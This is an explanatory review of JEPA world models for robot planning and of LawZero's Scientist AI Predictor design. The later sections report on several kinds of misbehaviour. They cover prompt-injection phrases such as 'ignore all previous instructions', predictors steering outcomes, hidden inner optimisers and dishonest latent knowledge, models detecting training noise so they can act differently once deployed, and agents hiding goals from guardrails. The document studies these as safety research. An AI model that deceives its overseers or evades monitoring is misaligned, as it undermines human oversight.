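On Push-T, the encoders rank in the same order for prediction and planning. On Wall, the ResNet version produced the second most accurate images but was the worst planner. An image of two rooms can be almost all correct and still misplace the small dot that has to pass through the door. The table also shows that planning with the same DINOv2 network succeeded on Push-T 44% of the time when the network supplied one vector and 90% when it supplied patches, which preserve where things are.

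More recordings improved both prediction and planning. As the Push-T dataset grew from 200 recordings to 18,500, image error fell from 0.056 to 0.005 and success rose from 8% to 92%. Even with general features, DINO-WM still had to learn the physics of particular objects. It succeeded in 82% of trials with walls and doors in new positions but in only 34% with blocks of unfamiliar shapes.

### LeWorldModel: learning features from the task's own recordings

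Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained an encoder and an action-conditioned predictor together, starting from pixels. The encoder has about 5 million parameters and the predictor about 10 million, and training takes a few hours on one graphics processor. The encoder reduces each frame to 192 numbers. The loss has two terms:

L = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Here ẑ is the predicted representation of the next frame, z is the actual one, and Z is a batch of representations. SIGReg, a penalty against collapse, projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from a standard bell curve. If the encoder gave every frame the same output, the values along each direction would be identical and the penalty would be large. The weight λ is the only setting that needs careful tuning, whereas PLDM, an earlier model trained from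 pixels, has six such weights.

Like DINO-WM, LeWorldModel learns without rewards or goals, but its encoder and predictor both learn from the same prediction error, so the actions influence the encoder as well as the predictor. Its compact representation makes planning up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, and a full plan takes less than a second.

Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VIScore*, collected success rates for the three models on four simulated tasks:

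| Model | Push-T | Two-joint arm | Move a cube | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 74% | 79% | 86% | 100% |
| PLDM | 78% | 78% | 65% | 97% |
| LeWorldModel | 96% | 86% | 74% | 87% |

These scores are approximate. Maes and colleagues also report 92% for DINO-WM on Push-T, probably for a version that receives the pusher's position as well as the image. When Wu and colleagues retested LeWorldModel with new starting points and goals, its score fell from 96% to 91% on Push-T and rose from 87% to 90% in the two rooms. Still, a small encoder trained only on the task did at least as well as DINOv2 on Push-T, while DINOv2 still did better on the cube, the most visually complex of the four tasks.

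Maes and colleagues also tested these models without a planner, by measuring surprise, the gap between what a model predicted and what happened. LeWorldModel's surprise rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place, and much less when an object changed colour. DINO-WM was the better planner in the cube task, but its surprise did not rise significantly for either event there. LeWorldModel also did better on a test without planning in the two-room task. A linear formula could recover the moving dot's position almost perfectly from LeWorldModel's representation (a correlation of 0.996) and less well from DINO-WM's (0.824), though a small neural network could recover it from either. Yet DINO-WM reached the goal in every trial and LeWorldModel did not.

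### LeWAM: learning to predict and to act together

DINO-WM and LeWorldModel learn to predict the effects of actions, but not which actions to take, which is what a policy learns. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), roboticists have traditionally trained the policy separately, so prediction errors never changed its weights. A world action model is a single network trained both to predict the effects of actions and to choose them.

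*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a JEPA with about 17 million parameters. A different model, from *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), is also called LeWAM. The encoder in Fu and Siebert's model feeds two branches. The state branch receives recorded actions and predicts the representation five steps later. The action branch receives a goal image and the number of steps remaining, and learns which actions the recordings contain in such situations.

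The action branch learns by flow matching. If A is a recorded sequence of ten actions and ε is random noise, training mixes them in a proportion s between 0 and 1:

A(s) = (1 − s)ε + sA

The branch learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded actions. To propose actions, it starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in eight steps, so different noise gives different proposals. In a test with two doors between the start and the goal, the model used both routes, while a version trained to predict one average action favoured one door and sometimes hit the wall.

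The full loss adds the two branches' errors to the SIGReg penalty, so both branches help train the encoder. To plan, the action branch proposes a few actions, the state branch predicts the result, and the two alternate until the plan is long enough. A few steps of gradient descent then adjust the actions to bring the predicted outcome closer to the goal. LeWAM made 52.5 plans per second, compared with 1.6 for LeWorldModel using the cross-entropy method.

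That version of LeWorldModel is also the baseline for LeWAM's main results. On tasks with much contact between the robot and objects, success rose from 28.6% to 89.7%, and across all ten simulated tasks it rose from 50.9% to 93.5%. On four tasks with a goal 100 steps away, it rose from 10.9% to 46.2%:

| Task | LeWorldModel, 25 steps | LeWorldModel, 100 steps | LeWAM, 25 steps | LeWAM, 100 steps |
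|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 68.7% | 2.7% | 94.7% | 43.3% |
| Move a cube | 100% | 4.0% | 100% | 82.0% |
| Cube, drawer, window and buttons | 44.7% | 36.0% | 82.7% | 56.0% |
| Button puzzle | 10.0% | 0.7% | 74.0% | 3.3% |

The cube task accounts for more than half of the long-horizon gain, and the button puzzle remained almost unsolved.

Fu and colleagues also found that a robot that did nothing passed the usual cube test 42.7% of the time when goals were 25 steps away, because the cube was often already close enough to its target. They then required the gripper to reach the right place too, which cut the figure to 2.7%. Earlier cube scores, including those for DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, probably count some trials that the robot could have passed without moving.

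### Where LeWAM's gains came from

Fu and colleagues suggest that the low baseline on contact-rich tasks reflects a failure of search as well as prediction, though they leave a rigorous test to later work. In a task where two arms pass an object between them, LeWorldModel succeeded 2.8% of the time, no better than a robot that did not move (3.3%). Each action has 14 numbers, which the cross-entropy method first draws from a broad bell curve. If none of the candidates touches the object usefully, the cost function barely distinguishes between them, however good the predictor is.

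LeWAM's policy avoids much of the search and performs well even without planning. Across four tasks, it succeeded in an average of 87.5% of trials when it acted directly and 93.8% when the model also predicted outcomes and refined the plan. Prediction and refinement therefore added about six percentage points at run time, mostly from Push-T. Predicting may also have improved the policy during training, but no component test checked this by training a policy without the prediction loss.

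To test whether training the predictor jointly with the action branch had improved it, Fu and colleagues removed that branch after training and planned with the cross-entropy method alone. LeWAM's predictor scored higher than LeWorldModel's on the cube task (86.0% to 63.8%) but lower on Push-T (84.0% to 92.4%). Neither difference is large enough to explain the headline results.

LeWAM also tests a frozen DINOv2 in place of its own encoder. Average success with planning fell from 91.5% to 82.7% when DINOv2 supplied its summary vector, and to 77.7% when it supplied the average of its patch features. Both versions discard the separate patch features that made DINO-WM work, so these results may not count against general features.

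The results on a real robot arm were more favourable to general features. With 13 to 34 minutes of demonstrations for each of three tasks, a LeWAM with the frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder succeeded in 32 of 90 trials, and one trained from scratch succeeded in 30. Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method without a world model, succeeded in 35. All three acted directly, without planning.

### Changing one part at a time

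The experiments in the table below changed one part and kept the rest fixed, all on Push-T.

| What changed | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: 200 → 18,500 recordings | 8% → 92% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Encoder: ResNet → DINOv2 patches | 20% → 90% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Search: gradient descent → cross-entropy method | 26% → 96% | Maes and colleagues |
| Search: gradient descent → cross-entropy method | 28% → 86% | Zhou and colleagues |
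| Predictor size: tiny → small → base | 81% → 96% → 87% | Maes and colleagues |
| Goal distance: 25 → 50 → 75 steps | 91% → 44% → 21% | Wu and colleagues |

The ranges depend on how bad the worst option was, so they do not give a strict ranking. But changing only the search method changed success by 58 to 70 points, about as much as changing the encoder. Making the predictor larger eventually made planning worse. The fall in success with distance is also not inevitable. Wu and colleagues cite a hierarchical version of DINO-WM that still succeeded 61% of the time at 75 steps, compared with 17% for the ordinary version.

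The broadest study of this kind is *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* by Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Meta and several universities. They started from DINO-WM and varied the encoder, predictor, training loss, history length, amount of data and planner. They tested the resulting systems in simulation and on recordings of a real Franka arm.

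Terver and colleagues' results on encoders cast some doubt on the idea that learning to predict video prepares a model for planning. DINO encoders clearly beat V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 encoders of the same size, although only the V-JEPA encoders had learned from motion. Terver and colleagues suggest that DINO separates objects more sharply, so when an object moves, only a few patches change and the predictor can easily learn the effect. The later V-JEPA 2.1 redesign, which aimed to restore spatial detail, fits this explanation.

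The best planner depended on the task. Gradient methods did well in MetaWorld, where the arm can usually move straight towards the goal, and very poorly in mazes, where they got stuck. The cross-entropy method was the best overall. Giving the model two frames of history instead of one helped a lot, since velocity cannot be read from a single frame. Direct readings of the robot's own position also helped consistently. Without them, the arm came close to its goal and then hovered around it, because small movements barely changed the image features.

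Larger encoders and deeper predictors did not help in simulation, but both helped on real robot recordings. The lack of benefit from larger models in Push-T may therefore be due more to that task than to planning in general.

Terver and colleagues combined the best choices into one model per setting. These models beat DINO-WM on all eight tests, by 2 to 15 points. They also beat V-JEPA 2-AC, which the team had retrained after fixing a bug in its loss, on two of three tests, but were slightly worse at placing objects in a simulated kitchen (30.7% against 33.1%). So tuning every part improved results less than choosing a suitable search method over an unsuitable one.

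### How an accurate predictor can mislead a planner

Terver and colleagues report that even models that could faithfully predict the results of many actions did not always plan well. One reason is that "accurate" can refer to one step or to many. They derive a limit on the error after H steps:

error(H) ≤ δ · (Λᴴ − 1) / (Λ − 1)

δ is the error of one prediction made from a real frame, and Λ measures how much the predictor can magnify an error in its input. Suppose one predictor has δ = 1 and Λ = 1.5, and another has δ = 1.2 and Λ = 1.2. The other is 20% worse at a single step. After six steps, however, its limit is 11.9, compared with 20.8.

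Training a model on its own predictions can make this kind of trade. It probably lowers Λ but raises δ somewhat, because the model has to handle more varied inputs. Training on two steps worked best in simulation, but six steps worked best on real robot data, which agrees with RoboJEPA's need for longer predictions around obstacles.

Low training error can also be misleading. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of DINO-WM whose predictor could see later frames, and it learned to copy them. Those frames aren't available during planning, and with a three-frame history this version succeeded on Push-T in 8% of trials, compared with 92% for the normal version.

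Another problem is that a planner searches for low predicted cost, and it may find it in the places where the predictor is wrong. Wu and colleagues built a test for this into VIScore, a measure of how suitable a world model is for planning. It multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

- Veracity is high when the error of a multi-step prediction is small compared with the precision the task requires.
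- Influence is high when different actions lead to futures that the predictor can tell apart. It stops rising once the model has enough of this ability.
- Sobriety is high when a search rarely finds plans that look better than an expert's. Since the expert's actions really did reach the goal, a plan that looks better has usually exploited an error.

VIScore's rank correlation with planning success was at least 0.75 across tasks, and it did better than measures of the encoder alone. Prediction accuracy is part of the score, but a model that predicts very accurately can still score near zero.

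The fault may also lie in the cost function used to score plans. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang found that, in model-predictive control, scoring a plan by its final state can make a good model of the LeWorldModel type look bad, because the robot replans before reaching that state. Scoring the plan by its state at the point of replanning restored performance on Push-T and in the two-room task. This does not explain the two-room result of Maes and colleagues, who carried out their plans in full, but it is another case of planning improving with no change in prediction.

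### How much goal-free research gives to agents

One reading of this evidence is that general representations carry over to control almost unchanged. DINO-WM supports it best, since it used DINOv2 without adjusting it for any of the six tasks. The tie between V-JEPA 2.1 and an encoder trained from scratch on a real arm also supports it. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a study that found that a video model's features become relevant to action through learning to predict, not through learning to reconstruct images. Consistent with that finding, adding an image-reconstruction loss lowered success on Push-T from 92% to 80% for DINO-WM and from 96% to 86% for LeWorldModel. If this reading is right, anyone who releases a good general encoder has already done much of the perceptual work for people building agents.

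The alternative is that large gains come only when training includes actions. This is true of every system here in a weak sense, because even DINO-WM needed a predictor trained on recorded actions. LeWAM also learned to produce actions that suit a goal, so its action branch is goal-directed even without a planner, unlike the predictors in DINO-WM and LeWorldModel. Since that branch accounts for most of LeWAM's success, its large improvement over LeWorldModel is mainly evidence for the value of a policy, and goal-free research would not have produced a policy.

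Weak features have remedies besides actions. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) found that encoders like LeWorldModel's can avoid collapse and still omit physical quantities that a planner needs. Training the encoders to output those quantities improved the encoder, the predictor and planning, especially when data were scarce. This training involves no goals, and it would help a model used only for forecasting as much as one that controls a robot.

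The first reading holds up better for perception and the second for choosing actions. How much perception is worth depends on the setting. In simulation, with thousands of recordings of one simple scene, a 5-million-parameter encoder can learn what it needs from scratch. Real scenes are more varied and robot data are scarcer, and Terver and colleagues found that larger encoders helped there and that DINOv3 clearly beat DINOv2. Goal-free research is therefore likely to help agents more outside laboratory benchmarks than the Push-T scores suggest. It can also contribute directly to the policy, since some world action models train on video without action labels, including video of human hands. Even so, *OpenWAM* (2026), which trained such models on human and robot data, lists larger datasets with precise action labels among the most promising next steps.

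The benefit in the other direction is uneven. Fu and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the objects' states a linear formula could recover from each model's representation. In the button puzzle, it recovered 60% from LeWorldModel and 37% from LeWAM, but in the scene with the drawer and window, it recovered 40% from LeWorldModel and 48% from LeWAM. LeWAM's representation consistently recorded the robot's own position better, which matters a great deal for controlling the robot but much less for predicting what will happen to the objects.

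## The Scientist AI Predictor: a world model trained without goals

Researchers could test DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and LeWAM by counting how often each system reached its goal. Nobody can yet run an equivalent test on Scientist AI, which exists only as a design and a mathematical argument that the design is safe. It would also estimate how likely statements are to be true, rather than predict what a scene will look like next.

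### From rival theories to one Predictor

The inference machine in the 2025 proposal answers a query by weighing the world model's theories. If D is the available data, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(theory | D) · P(y | x, theory)

where the sum runs over the theories. Suppose a town asks whether the fish in its lake will die this summer. One theory blames fertiliser from farms and implies a 60% chance, while another blames last year's heat and implies 10%. If the data give the fertiliser theory a probability of 0.8 and the heat theory 0.2, the answer is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The answer stays cautious for as long as a plausible rival theory remains.

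When a theory can be anything people could write down, the sum has too many terms to compute, so a neural network has to approximate it. Bengio's group has done this on a small scale with GFlowNets, networks that learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a given score.

In July 2026 a team led by Bengio published a more detailed design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. A network called the Predictor, written Q, now answers the queries, and another, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain the data. Fornasiere and colleagues describe this arrangement as "a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator".

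The Predictor takes a statement y and a context x and outputs Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. A language model instead estimates how likely each word is to come next in a text, whether or not the text is true.

Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that making a system honest in this way requires changing only the training objective and how the data is processed. The Predictor can therefore use the same architectures and raw text as today's language models, but not their weights, because the safety argument requires a network that has learned only from rewritten text.

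### One forum post becomes a training record

Suppose someone writes on a forum in 2025 that steps X, Y and Z will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. A language model trained on this post would learn to write it. Scientist AI first puts the post through contextualisation, which turns each piece of data into either a factual statement or a communication act. Factual statements are direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results. Everything else, including this post, becomes a communication act, which records who said what, where and when.

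The post is a communication act, so the record reads something like "User U wrote on forum F in May 2025: 'X, Y and Z will produce at least five grams of the toxin.'" This record is true even if the recipe doesn't work. The July paper treats the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards in the same way. It also converts strings that make no claim, so "Hello!" becomes the fact that a certain person said hello.

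The Predictor is designed to learn from human text without learning to behave like the people who wrote it. For example, it would treat a plea not to be shut down as evidence about the plea's author. This should also weaken a common attack on language models, in which a document contains an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions", because the Predictor would process the instruction as something that somebody wrote.

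The team sets out what contextualisation must achieve but describes no working pipeline and gives no error rate. The boundary between the two kinds of record is also less clear than the definitions suggest. The July paper lists "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and LawZero does the same with the statement that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. Both are conclusions drawn from many measurements, not measurements or proofs themselves. Elsewhere, the July paper treats published scientific theories as communication acts, so that the Predictor need not treat the current consensus as true. Designers would have to decide which conclusions are secure enough to count as facts, and the Predictor would take those decisions as given. The team expects rare mistakes and suggests checks on data quality, but it leaves attacks on the rewriting software for later work.

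### Explaining why somebody wrote it

The Predictor is trained on a fixed set of records, D. Its target is the Bayesian posterior P(y | x, D), under a prior that favours causal models with short descriptions. The training error, J(Q), is zero only if the Predictor gives the exact posterior probability for every query.

When training reaches the forum post, the Explainer proposes hidden statements that could account for it, such as "User U is a chemist" or "User U copied the recipe from a novel". Whenever somebody has made a claim, the Explainer must also propose the claim itself, in this case that X, Y and Z produce at least five grams of the toxin. The Predictor assigns each hidden statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities to explain the records better.

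Without the compulsory statement, the network could reduce its error by learning only what forum users tend to write. The statement forces it to estimate whether the recipe is true. That hidden fact is also relevant to other records, such as a laboratory's measurements, a chemist's rebuttal or a translation of the recipe. The team argues that one fact that helps explain all these records is more compact than a separate account of each author's words, and that facts will therefore come to dominate the Predictor's explanations.

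This seems plausible for chemistry, where researchers can eventually check many claims by measurement. It is less certain for subjects where almost every record is an opinion, and the team calls it an assumption that experiments should test. A related assumption is that the network will interpret statements about things nobody has observed as intended.

After training, the Explainer can also propose several sets of hidden statements for the same query, and the system averages the probabilities that the Predictor derives from them. For the toxin recipe, three sets might give 50%, 57% and 58%, which average to 55%.

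The paper's main accuracy result is a proof that unjustified confidence becomes vanishingly rare as training continues. For example, the Predictor would be unjustifiably confident if it gave a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%, or below 5% when the posterior gives it more than 10%. But the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the queries people ask, which is most of what a sceptic would want shown.

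### Releasing the answer or withholding it

A user now asks whether X, Y and Z will produce five grams of the toxin. The scaffold, the ordinary code around the model, obtains the Predictor's estimate of 55%. Before releasing it, the scaffold uses the Predictor as a guardrail and asks how likely a harmful event H would be if the user received the answer, and how likely H would be if the user received none. It compares the two using log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)):

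added risk = log-odds(H if the answer is released) − log-odds(H if it is withheld)

In LawZero's version of this example, releasing the answer brings a 30% chance of harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds from −4.6 to −0.8, an added risk of about 3.7. This is far above any sensible threshold, so the scaffold returns the symbol "noprediction".

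The rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe. The team acknowledges that cases where withholding one could cause harm, such as a question about a medical emergency, need a different analysis. Small risks can also accumulate. If each answer is allowed to add 0.01 to the log-odds of harm and the effects add up, a thousand answers could add 10, enough to raise a one-in-a-million chance of harm to about 2%. A real system would need a limit on total risk over its whole period of use, and the team leaves the design of that limit to future work.

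The same network also produces the answer and judges whether it is dangerous, so an error about chemistry could affect both the answer and the judgment. *AI Safety* (2026), which places Scientist AI within a larger system of controls, recommends supplementing the Predictor with different and partly independent checks. In its example, an agent proposes a software patch, and the Predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Independent tests could then catch errors in those estimates.

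### Forecasting effects without being trained to cause them

To act as a guardrail, the Predictor must forecast the effects of its own answers. This ability could be dangerous in a network that had learned to choose answers for their effects. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer at the World Cup who wants to make accurate predictions and can do so by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly.

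Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent the network from learning this strategy. The training objective, the updates and the choice of which saved version to keep must never reward, penalise or select a Predictor for what its answers cause or would be expected to cause. The footballer's strategy works because the match is played after the prediction and determines how the prediction is scored. The Predictor's answers cannot change the records it learns from, because those records existed before training began.

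The Predictor can still learn cause and effect from those records. For example, if the records show that drivers avoid a bridge after a traffic warning, the Predictor could use that pattern to forecast the effect of its own warning. Training penalises it for an inaccurate forecast, but never for the traffic that follows a real warning. If people later record that traffic, the record can enter the dataset for a new training run as an ordinary observation. A stop-gradient, which V-JEPA 2 also uses, could enforce the separation by keeping errors in forecasts of the future from changing the Predictor's explanations of the past.

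An answer that ignored its own effects would often be wrong. If a forecast of an 80% chance of a jam leads so many drivers to stay away that the real chance falls to 30%, the forecast defeats itself. The scaffold therefore looks for a value q that remains correct after its release:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

The notation "do" marks the release of a number as an action, which can change the Predictor's expectations about the future but is not evidence about the past. For the bridge, 50% might be self-consistent, meaning that the predicted probability is still 50% once that number is released. Some questions have several such values, as when a bank fails only if people expect it to. The scaffold's code, rather than the network's weights, must then choose a value and therefore an outcome. It does this by explicit rules that people can inspect, such as taking the value with the least predicted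 harm.

An example in the July paper shows why accuracy does not determine the prediction in such cases. A counter moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals whatever probability the Predictor gives between 25% and 75%, so every prediction in that range is correct. A Predictor that gave 75% when the counter was left of position 5 and 25% when it was right of 5 would be perfectly accurate and would also drive the counter towards 5.

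The formal definition of consequence-invariance rules out this behaviour by symmetry. Left and right are interchangeable in the example, so the chance of a step to the right at position 3 must equal the chance of a step to the left at position −3. The steering Predictor gives 75% for one and 25% for the other, so it violates the definition. But a Predictor that drove the counter towards 0 would satisfy it, because 0 is its own mirror image. How well the definition protects against steering depends on how many such symmetries the real world contains, which the team does not analyse.

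The team also requires the symmetry only of the training process, since a half-trained network will make asymmetric errors. It concedes that the formal version would be hard to verify by observing a system's outputs. The informal rule is easier to follow within a single training run, because a laboratory can freeze the data and use only that data to choose between saved versions of the model. It would be harder to follow over several generations of models, because a laboratory that kept funding whichever designs had produced good results in use would be selecting by consequences, even if it followed the rule in every run.

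### Theorem 5.26: a limit on dangerous Predictors

Training starts from random weights and processes the data in a random order, so the resulting Predictor depends partly on chance. Theorem 5.26 concerns the probability that this Predictor is dangerous. The paper defines a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit compared with a system that never answers. This comparison uses probabilities from the exact posterior, so a Predictor cannot avoid being classed as dangerous by underestimating its own risk.

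The team groups possible Predictors into loss bands, so that those in a band have nearly the same training error. At every step of training,

Pr(dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

Before training, when the weights are random, some fraction of the Predictors in each band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band.

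The table shows how the proof works, with invented numbers and C_bad equal to 10.

| Loss band | Dangerous before training | Most that can be dangerous after training | Share of training runs in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High error | 4 per million | 40 per million | 10% |
| Medium error | 2 per million | 20 per million | 30% |
| Low error | 1 per million | 10 per million | 60% |

The overall probability is at most 0.1 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 16 per million. R_shell is 4 per million, so the theorem gives a looser limit of 40 per million. That limit holds however the runs are distributed, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. In symbols, with B standing for a band:

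Pr(dangerous) = Σ Pr(dangerous | B) · Pr(B) ≤ C_bad · R_shell · Σ Pr(B) = C_bad · R_shell

The last step uses the fact that the shares add up to 1.

This limit is algebra, as the team says, and it would apply equally to a system trained to cause harm. Training would then favour dangerous Predictors, making C_bad enormous and the limit useless. The case for Scientist AI therefore depends on the reasons for expecting both C_bad and R_shell to be small. C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that directly favours dangerous Predictors. R_shell should be small because a serious harm would require many errors that fit together.

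Nobody can compute either number in practice. R_shell is especially hard to estimate because almost no network with random weights is as accurate as a trained one, so nobody will ever draw a network from the low-error bands by chance. Researchers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in a narrow band, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

The theorem also leaves out a necessary condition, that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail over a whole period of use. With that condition, the team also offers a simpler result that does not depend on C_bad. As training brings the Predictor closer to the posterior, the risk of the complete system approaches the posterior's risk. This result does not establish how dangerous a Predictor might be before it reaches the posterior, and every real Predictor only approximates the posterior.

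### Ten thousand errors or one blind spot

The July paper illustrates R_shell with a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. The harmful event is severe psychological harm to a large number of users who were healthy at the start. The chatbot would have to influence each of them gradually, and the guardrail would have to approve reply after reply that made the user more vulnerable. Suppose this takes 100 wrong approvals for each of 100 users, or 10,000 in all, and that 1% of the Predictors in a loss band would make any particular one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be

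(10⁻²)^10,000 = 10^−20,000

The team says that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of Predictors that make the whole pattern of errors.

An appendix makes a similar argument with geometry. It treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with d dimensions, of which m matter for the harm. If the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, the chance that at least a share v of its squared length lies in those m dimensions is at most

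exp(−(d/2) · [v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b))]), where b = m/d

If 100 of a million dimensions are relevant and the dangerous share is 1%, the limit is about 10^−7,860. The full argument also allows for starting weights that favour dangerous Predictors, the number of ways the harm could occur, and the possibility that something available during training, such as the size of the gradients, happens to identify the dangerous Predictors.

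These tiny numbers depend on errors having many separate causes, but a neural network's errors often share a cause. If one Predictor in a thousand underestimated the harm of emotional dependence, it might approve most of the 10,000 replies for that single reason. R_shell would then be at least about one in a thousand, no matter how many users the chatbot had. The team recognises in its geometric argument that the protection can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that many networks share.

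The design's best protection against blind spots is to require that training give substantial weight to questions about harm. A blind spot that affected many such questions would then raise the training error, and further training would tend to correct it. This works where the records reveal the harm, but it offers much less protection against a new kind of harm that the records barely cover. The exact posterior would at least be uncertain there, and a cautious guardrail would withhold more answers.

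### Hidden optimisers and hidden knowledge

An older worry about predictors is that the network that best fits the data may contain a process that plans towards goals. *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that goal-directed reasoning is more general than simple rules, so training for accuracy may favour it. A commenter objected that the post's examples begin with an agent already locked in a box, whereas developers make predictors by fitting a model to past observations.

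The July paper answers that its argument does not depend on where dangerous errors come from. A goal-directed process that arises inside the network during training (an inner optimiser) would still have to keep a long series of risk estimates too low. Those underestimates would raise the training error, and Predictors that make them should be rare at every level of training loss. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* likewise argues that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

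The difficulty then lies in the theorem's two numbers. A hidden goal is another single cause that could coordinate thousands of errors, so counting the errors does not show that hidden goals are rare. C_bad could also grow even if training never rewards consequences. If a network that contained a planner learned faster or explained the records better, ordinary training would favour it for its accuracy. The team allows for this accidental selection and expects it to be limited, but has not measured it.

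A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raised a different doubt about the word "non-agentic". The commenter argued that a network that rates chess moves is a classifier, but becomes a chess player once somebody plays its top-rated moves. This objection is about how the complete system is used, while the July paper's guarantee covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor. The team accepts that a scaffold can make the whole system agentic.

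Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it has internally represented as true, rather than what its trainers would accept. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness, which means giving true answers, from honesty, which means reporting one's own beliefs. Developers can reward truthfulness on questions whose answers they can observe, but a system trained this way may still be dishonest on questions unlike those in training. This matters for the Predictor because only measurements, code outputs and proofs check its factual statements directly. Its estimates of someone's intentions, or of a harm that has never happened, depend on how well training on those checkable statements generalises.

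The team claims a partial solution. The Predictor represents observed and hidden facts in the same language, so a user can ask whether a claim is true and, separately, what people would say about it. The Explainer must output the hidden facts behind an answer, and their probabilities are used to compute the answer. An explanation that sounded good but did not support its conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent and raise the training error.

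The team concedes that a network could contain knowledge that it cannot express in words. According to Bengio, the system may leave out things it knows but will not state falsehoods, so people can trust it when it is highly confident. For a guardrail, however, an omission could be as harmful as a falsehood. If the network had internally detected signs of an attack but its stated risk remained at 1%, the scaffold would let the action through. The team replies that its theorem does not require a complete solution, because such failures would cause the harms it considers only if they formed a coordinated pattern. This reply again depends on R_shell being small.

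### Tests that LawZero has proposed but not reported

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the July paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It says the result does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on the Predictor. It mentions experiments that could test the assumptions, but LawZero does not appear to have published results from any of them.

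LawZero's list of publications in late November 2026 contained no experiment on a Predictor, but this is weak evidence that none existed, because the list also omitted the July paper. The only experimental study on the list tested existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers switched off parts of a model's internal activity or added random noise to it while the model processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use the switching-off technique, called dropout, during training, so a model that detects it might be able to distinguish training from real use. A Predictor with that ability could pass its tests and behave differently afterwards.

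Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published on 10 November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These would first monitor other companies' AI systems and block actions whose predicted risk is too high.

Some of the proposed tests would need little beyond a trained Predictor. Researchers could check whether it gives the same probability to a statement and its translation, or whether its answers differ appropriately between "X is true" and "somebody said X". They could also search for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar training error. A less demanding first step would be to fine-tune an existing language model on rewritten text with the new objective. The team says this could provide evidence that the method makes a model safer and better at reasoning. The safety argument would still not cover such a model, because its original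 weights were trained to imitate people.

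## Turning the Predictor into an agent

The safety argument for the Predictor doesn't cover a goal that someone adds after training. Bengio has described turning the Predictor into an agent this way as both a danger and a plan.

### From misuse to research goal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists conversion into an agent among the ways a Scientist AI could go wrong, and warns that a user could do it by accident. One obstacle is that the proposed system has no memory. Each query starts a fresh copy, and the same query always gets the same answer. But the paper explains how to supply a memory from outside, by adding the system's earlier answers and any new observations to the next query.

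According to the same paper, a guardrail around somebody else's powerful agent might fail if that agent hid its goals, so stronger guarantees would probably require limits on how developers design the agent itself. The paper suggests "a Scientist AI turned into an agent", with guardrails attached, as a good starting point. It adds that people may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend themselves against a rogue system, which could be a non-agentic AI that hostile actors had converted into an agent. The paper suggests that a non-agentic Scientist AI could help researchers find out whether anyone can build such an agent safely. In the April talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) also presented the approach as a possible path to safe agents.

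The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues allows for agents built on the Predictor but leaves their safety for later work. There is also commercial pressure to build agents. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 16 April 2026, wrote that until recently the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI had been that the world wants agents and Scientist AI isn't one.

### Asking about the user's goal and the safety goal

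In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described an "agentic Scientist AI" as the next step after the guardrail. It starts from a trained Predictor, which can already estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal in a given context. Querying the Predictor about each available action yields a policy. Wiblin remarked that critics had once objected that the oracle seemed too easy to turn into an agent. Bengio agreed that his plan was basically to do the same thing while preserving the safety properties.

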